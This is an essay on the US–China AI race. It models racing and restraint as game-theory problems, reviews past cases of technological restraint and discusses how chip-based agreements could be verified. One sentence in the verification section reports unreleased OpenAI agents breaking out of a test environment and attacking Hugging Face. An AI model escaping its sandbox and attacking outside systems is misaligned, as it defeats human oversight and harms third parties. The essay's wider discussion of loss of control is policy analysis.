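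Now suppose that if either country races, there is a chance d of a catastrophe worth −6 to both. A country that races alone can then expect

4(1 − d) − 6d = 4 − 10d.

The same calculation gives −6d to a country that slows down while the other races, and 1 − 7d to each if both race. Slowing down together still gives each country 3. Racing alone gives 4 − 10d, which is less than 3 if d is above 10%. Above that level, a country that expects its rival to slow down does better by slowing down too. But if it expects its rival to race, it still does better by racing, because 1 − 7d is more than −6d unless catastrophe is certain.

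Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, though any of them could leave to chase a hare. The game has two stable outcomes, meaning that neither country could do better by changing its choice alone. Either both slow down or both race, depending on what each expects the other to do.

Let p be the chance that the other country slows down, and suppose d is 20%. Then the two choices are worth

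- slowing down: 3p − 1.2(1 − p) = 4.2p − 1.2
- racing: 2p − 0.4(1 − p) = 2.4p − 0.4

Slowing down is better if 1.8p is more than 0.8, so p must be above about 44%. For other values of d, the threshold is (1 − d) / (9d).

| Chance of catastrophe if anyone races | Value of racing alone | Slowing down is better if the other's chance of slowing down is above |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.5 | No chance is high enough |
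| 15% | 2.5 | 63% |
| 20% | 2 | 44% |
| 30% | 1 | 26% |
| 50% | −1 | 11% |

The dispute is therefore about how dangerous racing is and how far each side can trust the other. Someone who puts the danger at 5% should race even if Beijing is certain to hold back, while someone who puts it at 20% should slow down if Beijing is as likely as not to do the same. A critic quoted by Mateusz calls the extreme case a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively if either one finishes.

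The points are invented, and changing them moves the 10% threshold a long way. If catastrophe were worth −60, any danger above about 1.6% would make the game a stag hunt. If racing alone were worth 9, the danger would have to be above 40%. The example also assumes that slowing down removes the danger completely, so d is the extra danger from racing, not someone's whole p(doom). An accelerationist like Andreessen would also object to the first table, because if faster AI saves lives everywhere, racing together might be better than slowing down together.

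Both governments also have to believe in the danger. If Chinese officials put d at 5%, they will race whatever the United States does. An American government that knows this should race too, even if it puts d at 20%.

### If the rival will race anyway

If one country is already racing, the other gains (1 − 7d) − (−6d), or 1 − d, by racing too. The −6 cancels out, so making the disaster ten times worse would not change the decision. This happens when the disaster would hit both countries whoever caused it, because a country then cannot escape it by waiting. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the finance scholar David Tan calls this the "cancellation effect".

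Tan concludes that fear of catastrophe will not stop a race that has already started. He describes a "suicide region", a range of conditions in which governments would deploy AI even though they expected to lose by it. A worse catastrophe enlarges this region because it increases the expected loss from deployment without making governments less willing to deploy. He contrasts his result with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of RAND, in which countries are still deciding whether to start a race. In that model, mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first.

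Tan's result depends on the assumption that a second racer adds no danger. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% with one racer. A country whose rival is already racing would do better to slow down if joining the race would raise that chance above about 31%. If a catastrophe is worth −60, the threshold falls to 21.4%. Two racers could well be more dangerous than one, since each would hurry the other and either project could go wrong. But someone who thinks their own country is much more careful than its rival could argue that joining the race lowers the danger by making the careless rival less likely to win.

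Tan suggests making developers liable for unsafe deployment and having the winner share its gains. In the original example, if a country that raced alone had to give the other slightly more than one of its four points, each country would do better by slowing down, whatever the other did. But a country with a decisive strategic advantage could break its promise to share.

Real rivals are also rarely equal. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, give one country a head start and let each choose between pausing, which they treat as safe, and racing, which carries a 15% chance of catastrophe. They find four possible situations:

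- In "safe harmony", both countries pause because racing is too dangerous for either.
- In "preemption", both race.
- In "trust", the game is a stag hunt.
- In "subversion", the leader pauses and the country behind races to overtake it.

Opponents of an American slowdown fear subversion. Preemption is most likely when the two countries are almost level, which is worrying if the American lead is only a few months. A pause is easier to sustain if winning brings less of an advantage, or if neither side is sure that superintelligence is possible.

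Roussel and colleagues concede that room for a moratorium is limited now but think it is growing, because people increasingly see loss of control as a serious danger. Two of the seven work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Much of their evidence consists of open letters and opinion polls, which reveal little about what leaders in Washington and Beijing believe.

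### "Racing to the Precipice"

Developers can also race more or less carefully. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, built a model of how competition affects their precautions. It has five variables:

| Variable | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n | The number of teams trying to build the first powerful AI |
| c | A team's capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ |
| µ | How much capability matters compared with cutting corners |
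| s | The precautions a team takes, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety) |
| e | Enmity, or how much a team minds another team's success, from 0 to 1 |

Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus precautions (c − s) wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's own level of precautions. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e is the enmity between teams. At the highest enmity (e = 1), a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

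By taking slightly fewer precautions, a team becomes more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does. Each team cuts precautions until these two effects balance. If no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, each chooses s = µ/(en), or complete safety if that comes to more than 1. The chance of disaster is then 1 − µ/(en). Their formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 1:

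| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

These results show whether each variable raises or lowers the risk, but they are not forecasts, because nobody has measured enmity or µ for real AI companies. More teams generally make disaster more likely, and so does more enmity. But adding teams can lower the risk if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams in the race.

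Surprisingly, information increases the risk. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that knows a rival is close has a reason to skimp on safety. If everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to complete safety. The leader can be only as cautious as its lead allows, much as Amodei proposes for the democracies. Halving the enmity doubles the caution that the same lead allows. At lower enmity, it can also be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own, as the last two rows show.

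The model assumes that the first powerful AI settles the contest, that precautions always slow a team down, and that every team feels the same enmity toward every other. Teams choose their precautions without an agreement, and they cannot copy one another. The assumption about speed matters most for policy. If safety rules delay developers by only a few days, as Scott Alexander estimates, developers gain very little by skipping them. A slowdown would delay them more, so they would be more tempted to abandon it.

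### When the players can respond to each other

Governments and companies can change course when a rival breaks a truce. Suppose two countries play the original prisoner's dilemma every year, with no chance of catastrophe. Each slows down until the other races, and then races forever. A country that breaks the truce gains one point that year, because it gets 4 instead of 3, but loses two points every year afterward. Breaking the truce brings no net gain if each year counts at least a third as much as the year before. Even a prisoner's dilemma can therefore produce restraint, unless a single year of racing would win the contest for good.

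In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied whether AI companies might slow down out of self-interest, without government intervention. In their model, two companies choose their speed at every moment, while safety research advances at a steady rate that is slower than the companies' top speed. There is no danger until the leading company's capabilities get ahead of safety research. After that, the risk of disaster rises or stays the same as the gap grows, and a disaster would end both companies' profits.

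Under pacing, the leading company advances to a chosen distance beyond safety research, then waits for the research or its rival to catch up. If the danger is low, both companies race. If it is high, pacing is stable but racing at full speed all the time is not. In between, either can happen, as in a stag hunt. Two companies that are level with each other and not yet ahead of safety research both prefer pacing if the yearly risk from racing is greater than the profit growth they would give up. For example, if profits grew 10% a year when both raced but 6% when both kept to the speed of safety research, both would prefer pacing if the risk were constant and above 4% a year.

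The companies in this model care only about their own profits. If they also cared about the harm to everyone else, pacing would be easier to sustain. Faster safety research helps too, because companies can then advance faster without taking on more risk. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

They find that secrecy makes pacing harder, which seems to contradict the earlier result about information. Teams in the 2013 model choose their precautions once, so learning that a rival is close only gives them a reason to take fewer. When companies can respond to each other, information lets them catch cheating early. A company that can hide its progress until it releases a model gains more from cheating, because it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. This seems closer to the real situation, since AI companies often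 use new models internally before releasing them. Inspections might therefore make a slowdown easier to sustain by revealing hidden progress.

### "The Manhattan Trap"

Katzke and Futerman apply the stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma, to superintelligence. Their case against racing starts from the two beliefs that motivate it, which are the first two steps here:

1. Superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage.
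2. Governments understand this, and they care above all about survival.
3. A rival would therefore see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack before it succeeded.
4. An AI would probably gain such an advantage only by improving extremely fast, which would make loss of control both more likely and more disastrous.
5. The few people in charge of such an AI could dominate other Americans as well as foreign countries.
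6. So each country would prefer that nobody built superintelligence, and would race only if it expected the other to.

The United States could avoid the danger of war if its rivals did not understand superintelligence, did not notice the American project to build it, or expected to win the race themselves. But if they did not understand it, they would not be racing, so the United States would have no reason to hurry. They would probably notice the project, because it would need enormous data centers and a lot of power. And if they expected to win, the race would be too close for anyone to spend time on safety. Spying makes the problem worse, because if rivals can steal the research, the American lead disappears, and if they can't, they have more reason to attack.

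Katzke and Futerman accept that a country might still build superintelligence out of fear. In their example, the United States thinks it has a 90% chance of keeping control of a superintelligence it builds, and that there is a 20% chance China will build one if the United States does not. If it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, it will accept a 10% chance of disaster to avoid a 20% chance. By the same reasoning, it would hold back if an agreement made the chance of China going ahead less than 10%.

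They think an agreement would not need perfect inspections, because both countries would be much better off holding back together than racing. In their illustrative payoffs, a country gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if only the other races. Holding back is then the better choice if the other country is more than about 11% likely to hold back too. The threshold is this low because they assume that even winning the race would be worth only a fifth as much as mutual restraint, which someone who wants to race would dispute.

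The most plausible defense of racing is to deny step 4 and argue that a decisive lead could also build up gradually. Katzke and Futerman think this is less likely because rivals would see the lead coming and could steal the technology or attack. Their answer is reasonable, but it is a prediction about rivals' behavior and does not follow from the beliefs that motivate the race.

A defender could also deny step 1 and say that the United States only needs to stay generally ahead. That would reduce the dangers in steps 3 to 5, but it would also weaken the reason to hurry. Katzke and Futerman agree that a country can keep a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence. According to Mateusz, if neither country can gain a decisive advantage, a race might leave both worse off, in a standoff like the Cold War.

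### The triple risk

Rendall and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, assuming only that the first superintelligence might be decisive. Their three risks are losing the race, starting a war and losing control of AI. They treat concentrated power as a further problem, noting that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators at home.

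They are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that a race would lead to preventive war, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a country bombing a nuclear power's data centers to stop what looks like harmless research. They think an attack would become much more likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly.

Leaders who dismissed superintelligence would also underestimate the danger of losing control of it. In the example, they might act as though d were 2% when it was 20%. They would then be playing a prisoner's dilemma when a better-informed government would be playing a stag hunt.

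Rendall and colleagues want countries to share safety research even if they cannot agree to slow down, because no government gains if its rival loses control of an AI. They point out that the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. In the example, if both countries are going to race anyway, cutting the danger from 20% to 5% raises each country's payoff from −0.4 to 0.65, still much less than the 3 points from slowing down together. But 5% is also below the 10% needed for trust to persuade them to slow down, so better safety research could make a slowdown harder to agree on.

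### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

Countries could also deter one another from racing. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* that governments threaten to sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate the world through AI. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because both would be destroyed. Wang is the executive who had told Trump in a newspaper advertisement weeks earlier that America must win the AI war.

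The threats would escalate in stages, from cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centers. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer critics by arguing that countries would have strong reasons to sabotage such projects anyway. They want governments to make this less dangerous by warning each other which projects they would attack, keeping data centers open to observation and not fortifying them. They see this arrangement as temporary, lasting until countries can check on one another more reliably.

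In the original example, sabotage can discourage a country from racing even if it sees no danger of losing control. If sabotage has a chance q of succeeding and leaves the lone racer with nothing, racing alone is worth 4(1 − q) points. If q is above 25%, that is less than the 3 points from slowing down together.

The threat of sabotage deters a country only if sabotage would leave it worse off than restraint would. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that a sabotaged country loses only the AI program it would have had to give up anyway. If it still gets 3 points after sabotage, racing alone is worth 4 − q, which is more than 3 unless sabotage is certain to succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that protecting a project against sabotage would be expensive and would slow it down. This is plausible, but slowing a country down achieves less than deterring it from racing.

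The threat of sabotage also has to be believable. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Suppose sabotage would always restore the 3 points from mutual restraint unless it started a war worth −6. A country that would otherwise get 0 should attack only if the chance of war is below one in three, or lower still if the attack might fail.

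Wildeford and Delaney also think there is no clear moment to attack. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, and a rival may not be able to tell how dangerous a system has become. Hendrycks and Khoja would draw the line at a large fleet of AIs doing AI research without human help. They expect superintelligence to take months or years from that point, but David Abecassis of MIRI objects that it might take only days or weeks, too little time for anyone to respond. Even if Hendrycks and Khoja are right, the line may be hard to see, because companies already use AI for much of this research and could remove people from it gradually.

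Hendrycks and Khoja have a better answer to the objection that nobody may know who carried out an attack. Sabotage can stop a project whether or not the victim identifies the attacker. But the victim might blame the wrong country and retaliate against it.

Deterrence could also become less stable over time. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if companies learned to protect their projects from cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain. The paper predicts that deterrence will slow AI progress but not stop it permanently.

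MIRI's *Refining MAIM* notes that Yudkowsky proposed something similar in 2023, when he wrote that countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". The strikes he proposed would enforce an international moratorium, whereas deterrence by sabotage could begin without any agreement. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that this is an advantage because governments will not rush to accept inspections without a strong reason, which the threat of sabotage could provide.

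They also respond to the objection that poor intelligence could lead a country to attack too early. They say any race to superintelligence carries this danger. That is a good answer to people who would rather race, but it does not show that threats of sabotage are safer than an agreement both sides can check.

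## Have rivals held back from a dangerous technology before?

An agreement not to race would require the United States and China to give up something useful. Many people doubt that rivals ever do that, because they assume that somebody always builds a useful technology once people know how. Grace (2022) replied in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that the world "barely pursues any technologies".

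Katja Grace, writing for people who already feared AI, thought it odd that they would try to design a perfectly safe superintelligence but consider it unrealistic to talk anyone out of building a dangerous one. She listed valuable technologies that caution had slowed or stopped, including nuclear energy, fracking, genetically modified food and human cloning. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

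Useful technologies can also go undeveloped for years even when nobody opposes them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mold killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. That delay suggests economic forces are weaker than people think, though it doesn't show that anyone can deliberately resist them.

Grace also argues that no economic force would push developers to build an AI likely to destroy the world, because it would be as useless to them as a machine that spreads caviar on roads. But this would deter only developers who believe their AI is that dangerous, and many of those now spending billions on AI do not.

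### How many cases survive scrutiny?

Grace's group, AI Impacts, then looked for cases it could study in detail. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* counted a case only if someone had reason to expect substantial value from a technology but held back because of harms that would not directly affect them. These conditions exclude technologies that were useless or that mainly endangered their owners.

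Few cases have been through this test. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three that the group investigated and eleven that it considered plausible but did not investigate. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, summarizes the three:

- **Geoengineering.** Cooling the planet artificially might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year for a thousandth of the cost. Climate scientists and campaigners have blocked most of the research.
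- **Nuclear power.** Italy banned it, and safety rules in the United States made plants about ten times more expensive to build.
- **Human challenge trials.** Deliberately infecting volunteers might have brought Covid vaccines more than a month sooner. Ethics boards rarely allow such trials, and the first for a Covid vaccine came after regulators had approved several vaccines.

In all three cases, strong social norms discouraged people from going ahead, often backed by regulations. Regulators were also cautious because people blame them for approving something harmful but seldom for blocking something good. Restraint also tended to reinforce itself. Companies that built few reactors didn't learn to build them cheaply, and critics could call geoengineering unproven because nobody had been able to test it.

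Rick Korzekwa's main doubt is whether anyone was really tempted by these technologies. Society would have gained a great deal from earlier vaccines, for example, but Pfizer might have earned little extra from them. The three cases also involve little rivalry between states. France built reactors and Italy did not, but Italy could buy French electricity. The cases are good evidence that people can delay a valuable technology for decades, but weak evidence that a government would give up an advantage over an enemy.

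The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has collected far more examples. His *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) mentions nuclear-powered aircraft, a Soviet internet, and a proposed bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. It also notes that governments abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs they undertook or considered. Maas has a longer list of about 160 candidates but says that many need much more analysis. One doubtful example is the electric car. He attributes its decline in the early twentieth century to the masculine image of gasoline engines, but poor batteries explain it at least as well.

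Maas argues that people underestimate restraint because they remember the weapons that governments built and forget the ones they didn't. He is probably right, but a list of cases of restraint cannot show how common restraint is unless someone also counts the tempting technologies that people did build. For example, 160 cases of restraint would mean that people held back half the time if they built 160 other tempting technologies, but only about 1% of the time if they built 16,000.

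### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put genes from a tumor virus into *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut. Another biologist warned that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and the laboratory dropped the experiment.

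In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to stop two kinds of experiment. As *Trust in Science* describes them, one gave bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other combined DNA from animal viruses with DNA that could copy itself. The following February, about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference center in California and agreed, though not unanimously, to resume under strict rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued its version of the rules in July 1976, with precautions that ranged from ordinary good practice to airlocks and showers, depending on the danger.

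Nobody inspected laboratories during the moratorium on recombinant DNA research, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes it as universally observed. Afterward, the NIH could enforce its rules by withholding money, because it funded most of the research. The rules could be changed as scientists gained experience, and within a few years scientists had learned that the danger was minimal.

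The pause delayed some experiments by only about seven months and helped scientists avoid stricter laws. But money was already a factor. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium. One of the inventors, Herbert Boyer, helped found the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. Several teams then raced to make human insulin in bacteria. Yi (2025) notes in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* that one of these teams, at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the new safety rules.

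In *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, Berg (2004) doubted that the same approach would work for later disputes, which often involved economic self-interest and deep moral disagreement. AI companies in 2026 resemble the teams racing to make insulin much more than they resemble the scientists who signed the 1974 letter.

The claim that the pause was "universally observed" also has limits, because nobody outside the Soviet Union could have known which experiments its scientists had stopped. According to Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, the friendly Soviet delegates at Asilomar were involved in a secret biological weapons program.

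### The ban on biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would end its offensive biological weapons program, without requiring the Soviet Union to do the same. The United States destroyed its stockpiles in 1971 and 1972. According to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, the Soviet government first opposed a treaty that Britain had proposed, then changed its position in 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. Its members promised not to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons, but the treaty provided for no inspections. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

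Around the time the treaty opened for signature, Soviet leaders secretly began a larger program that used genetic engineering. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts five military sites and nearly 50 other institutes and factories, many of them part of a supposedly civilian drug organization called Biopreparat. An anthrax leak in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people in 1979, and the government blamed contaminated meat. Foreign governments learned the program's full size only after senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the program had violated the treaty, but Russian officials later denied it again.

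Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, gives one reason for the program that had little to do with the United States. Soviet biology was backward, and biologists who wanted to introduce genetic engineering won support by stressing its military uses. But Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports that Soviet officials also appear to have produced more anthrax because they wrongly believed the United States was still producing it. Nixon had stopped the American program, but these officials thought he was lying, so, as with the missile gap, one country was responding to a program that did not exist.

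In this case the rival did not stop, as predicted, yet the United States lost little by stopping. Its nuclear weapons could still deter a Soviet attack, and Nixon's advisers thought germs were unreliable weapons. A rival's cheating is a strong reason to continue only if the rival gains something important from it.

The treaty still has no formal means of verification. Negotiators tried to add one in the 1990s, but the talks ended in 2001. Members will review the treaty again in 2027. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) argues that the treaty played a major part in keeping biological weapons from spreading as widely as many people had feared. That seems right. The treaty made the weapons shameful for most governments, but it couldn't stop a powerful one that was willing to lie.

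### American and Soviet nuclear weapons

The United States and the Soviet Union failed to prevent a nuclear arms race when it would have been easiest. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control dangerous nuclear work. The United States would have kept its bombs until the system was running, but the Soviet Union wanted it to disarm first. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that Boudreaux and colleagues draw a lesson for AI from this: a rival won't regard a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. Amodei's plan for a slowdown has this problem, since he also wants to keep China short of chips.

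The two countries first limited their arsenals in 1972, when each already had more than 10,000 warheads.

| Year | American warheads | Soviet or Russian warheads |
|---|---|---|
| 1972, first limits | about 26,500 | about 14,500 |
| 1986, Soviet peak | about 23,000 | about 40,000 |
| 2025 | about 3,700 | about 4,300 |

The Soviet stockpile nearly tripled after the first agreement because it froze the number of missile launchers but not warheads, and engineers had learned to put several warheads on one missile. Later treaties went further. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles led the two countries to destroy 2,692 of them. The START treaty of 1991 limited each side to 6,000 deployed long-range warheads under its counting rules, and New START, signed in 2010, lowered the limit to 1,550.

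At first each side checked the other mainly with satellites, which could photograph missile silos and submarines in port. From 1987 they also accepted inspectors, and New START allowed 18 inspections a year. Despite these checks, the agreements eventually broke down. The United States left the intermediate-range treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of building a banned missile. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor.

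Enemies limited their most important weapons for decades, with some success. But they gave up surplus warheads and kept enough to destroy each other. Some later cuts came from the end of the Cold War rather than a treaty. The large remaining arsenals also made cheating less dangerous. If both countries had 1,550 deployed warheads and one secretly added 155, it would have 10% more than its rival but would still face devastating retaliation.

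The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is a closer precedent for AI, because it restricted a technology that neither side had fully developed. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to have no more than two missile defense sites each, and later lowered the limit to one. Each feared that a good defense would let the other attack without risking serious retaliation. The treaty lasted 30 years, until the United States withdrew in 2002. But the defenses of the time were expensive and unlikely to stop a large attack, which made them easier to give up than AI would be.

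### Cloning and gene-edited babies

In 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. Many governments soon banned the cloning of human babies, and in 2005 the UN General Assembly passed a nonbinding declaration against human cloning. The United States still has no federal law against it. Nobody has proved that they have cloned a person.

Heritable gene editing makes changes to an embryo's DNA that the resulting child can pass on. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He was trying to disable a gene that HIV usually needs to infect cells, although doctors already had safer ways to prevent infection. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment. In December 2019, after the birth of a third edited child, a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million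 yuan for practicing medicine illegally. China later made implanting edited embryos a crime.

Grace considers human genetic engineering a notable case because countries barely pursue it, even though it might make them more competitive and they have made no explicit agreement to avoid it. But a government that wanted cleverer workers would have to wait about 20 years for the children to grow up, and scientists don't know how to edit the many genes that affect intelligence. Parents who want to avoid an inherited disease can usually have doctors test their embryos instead of editing them. Governments have therefore given up little by holding back so far, although investors have begun to fund research on heritable editing.

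He Jiankui's case also shows how hard such a ban is to enforce. The authorities did not stop him before the twins were born, and he revealed the experiment himself. His punishment may deter other scientists who want recognition for their work, but it would do less to deter a clinic that kept its work secret.

### How AI compares

| | Cost of holding back | Lead at stake | Could others see cheating? |
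|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | A few months of some experiments | Scientific, then commercial | Only if scientists published or talked |
| Biological weapons | Low for a nuclear power | Military, but doubtful | Rarely |
| Nuclear arms limits | Moderate | Military | Yes, for missiles and silos |
| Cloning and heritable editing | Low so far | Distant | Rarely before a birth |
| Advanced AI | Very high | Commercial and military | Large data centers, yes; what they are doing, less easily |

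AI does badly in the first two columns. Maas says that restraint was easier when a technology took many steps to develop with no profitable product along the way, when one institution controlled its development, or when the public disliked it. Large language models earned money long before anyone could call them superintelligent, and several companies in two countries are improving them. Only public dislike has become more favorable to restraint since he wrote in 2022, as the anger over data centers and jobs in this year's midterms showed.

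Matthew Cobb, a historian of genetics, thinks no technology is inevitable, but that the time to restrict one is before companies start selling it. By that standard, restrictions on AI would come years too late. They are still possible, since governments have restricted profitable products such as leaded gasoline, but the companies that sell AI have much more to lose than Berg's colleagues did.

Governments may find AI easier to monitor than a germ laboratory because developers of the most capable models need huge numbers of advanced chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* points out that monitoring those chips is feasible largely because their manufacture is so complex and centralized. Korzekwa expects the history of nuclear power to be more relevant if powerful AI requires large facilities. But he warns that, to inspectors, a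 data center training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine.

This advantage may not last. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that the number of AI chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly and that researchers are learning to train models across widely separated computers. Nobody knows how far the chips could spread before restraint became impossible, and governments might not realize they had reached that point until after they had passed it.

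The industry's geographic concentration could also make restraint easier. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* argues that innovation in an industry usually happens in one or a few cities, and that when regulation crushes one of these clusters, that cluster typically doesn't just move elsewhere. This is a reason to doubt that an American law would simply send Anthropic's researchers to Beijing. The argument is less relevant to China, which already has its own clusters.

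### Is AI too different for any precedent to matter?

A skeptic can accept all these cases and still argue that none resembles AI. Scientists paused recombinant DNA experiments for a few months. The United States gave up biological weapons because it had better ones, and the nuclear powers kept thousands of warheads. No great power has given up a technology that promised enormous profits and a decisive military advantage while a rival was months behind. The United States thought it was in a similar position during the Second World War, and it built the atomic bomb.

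AI could also make a small amount of cheating more dangerous. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) argues that an agreement can hold only while each country has time to respond if the other secretly advances. A country that discovered 155 hidden warheads could respond by building more of its own, but in a fast takeoff, it might discover a hidden AI project too late to respond. Korzekwa makes a similar point about accidents. Two nuclear plants are about twice as dangerous as one, but a single AI system might endanger everyone, so AI rules that worked as well as those for nuclear power might still fail.

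This is a strong argument against expecting AI restraint to be easy, but governments would have a selfish reason to give up a superintelligence they could not control, since it might destroy them too. A government that gave up germ weapons, by contrast, lost a weapon it could have used. Among the four cases, perhaps only the risk of nuclear war gave rivals such a selfish reason to stop. Each side would still have to trust the other, as in a stag hunt, and Soviet officials didn't believe Nixon had given up germ weapons even though he had.

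The American renunciation of biological weapons, which has lasted 57 years, is a clear case of people holding back from a useful technology for good reason over a long period. One such case is enough to refute the rule that useful technologies always get built. Anyone who says AI is inevitable therefore needs a reason specific to AI, such as its profits or the difficulty of detecting cheating, rather than a general law of history.

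The same cases are very weak evidence against the claim that advanced AI is likely. A person could accept all of them and still reasonably think there is a 90% chance that someone will build superintelligence within 20 years. History also can't refute the claim that someone will build it eventually, because restraint could still end, however long it has lasted. But people who want a slowdown are asking for a delay of a few years, and the treaty on missile defense lasted for 30 years.

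## Could an agreement to slow AI be checked and enforced?

The United States and the Soviet Union could limit their missiles because each could count the other's silos by satellite. An agreement to slow AI would also need something outsiders could count, and most proposals focus on the specialized chips that developers use to train and run their models. These chips are expensive, only a few companies can make them, and a leading model needs thousands of them.

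### What would an agreement limit?

Negotiators could limit chips, training runs, research or the release of finished models. No single limit would cover everything, and each would need its own checks.

| Limit on | How outsiders could observe it | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Factory and sales records, location checks, inspections | What people do with the chips they may keep |
| Training runs | Data center records and measurements | Progress that comes from better methods |
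| Research | Interviews, whistleblowers, access to company records | Ideas that people work on privately |
| Release | Public launches, tests by outside evaluators | Models that a company uses only internally |

A limit on release would be the easiest to check, but a company could still use its best model internally to build the next one. Unreleased models can also be dangerous. According to the Institute for Progress, the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were unreleased models that had broken out of a test environment.

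Limits on training usually set a maximum number of FLOP, the arithmetic operations a computer performs. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which set a maximum. These maximums range from 10²⁴ FLOP to 10²⁷, a thousand times higher.

A slowdown might use a conditional rule instead of a fixed maximum. The Institute for Progress suggests one for AI that does AI research. The government would decide in advance which kinds of automated research were too dangerous, and companies that reached that point would have incentives to move chips and staff to safety work or new applications. AI might still improve much faster than it does today. This rule would cost less than a ban, but inspectors would have to know what a company's AI agents were working on, which is harder to find out than how many chips it owns.

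### Counting chips and locating them

New chips are fairly easy to count. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the smallest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could follow every new chip from these few factories to a registered data center.

Chips already sold are a bigger problem. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace most of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

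Governments could also check whether a chip is where its owner says it is. A trusted server sends the chip a message and measures how long the answer takes. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometers of the server. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) rate this method as highly effective and not invasive, and think governments could introduce it within about a year. Nobody yet uses it to enforce export controls, and it reveals little about chips that are still in transit or in storage.

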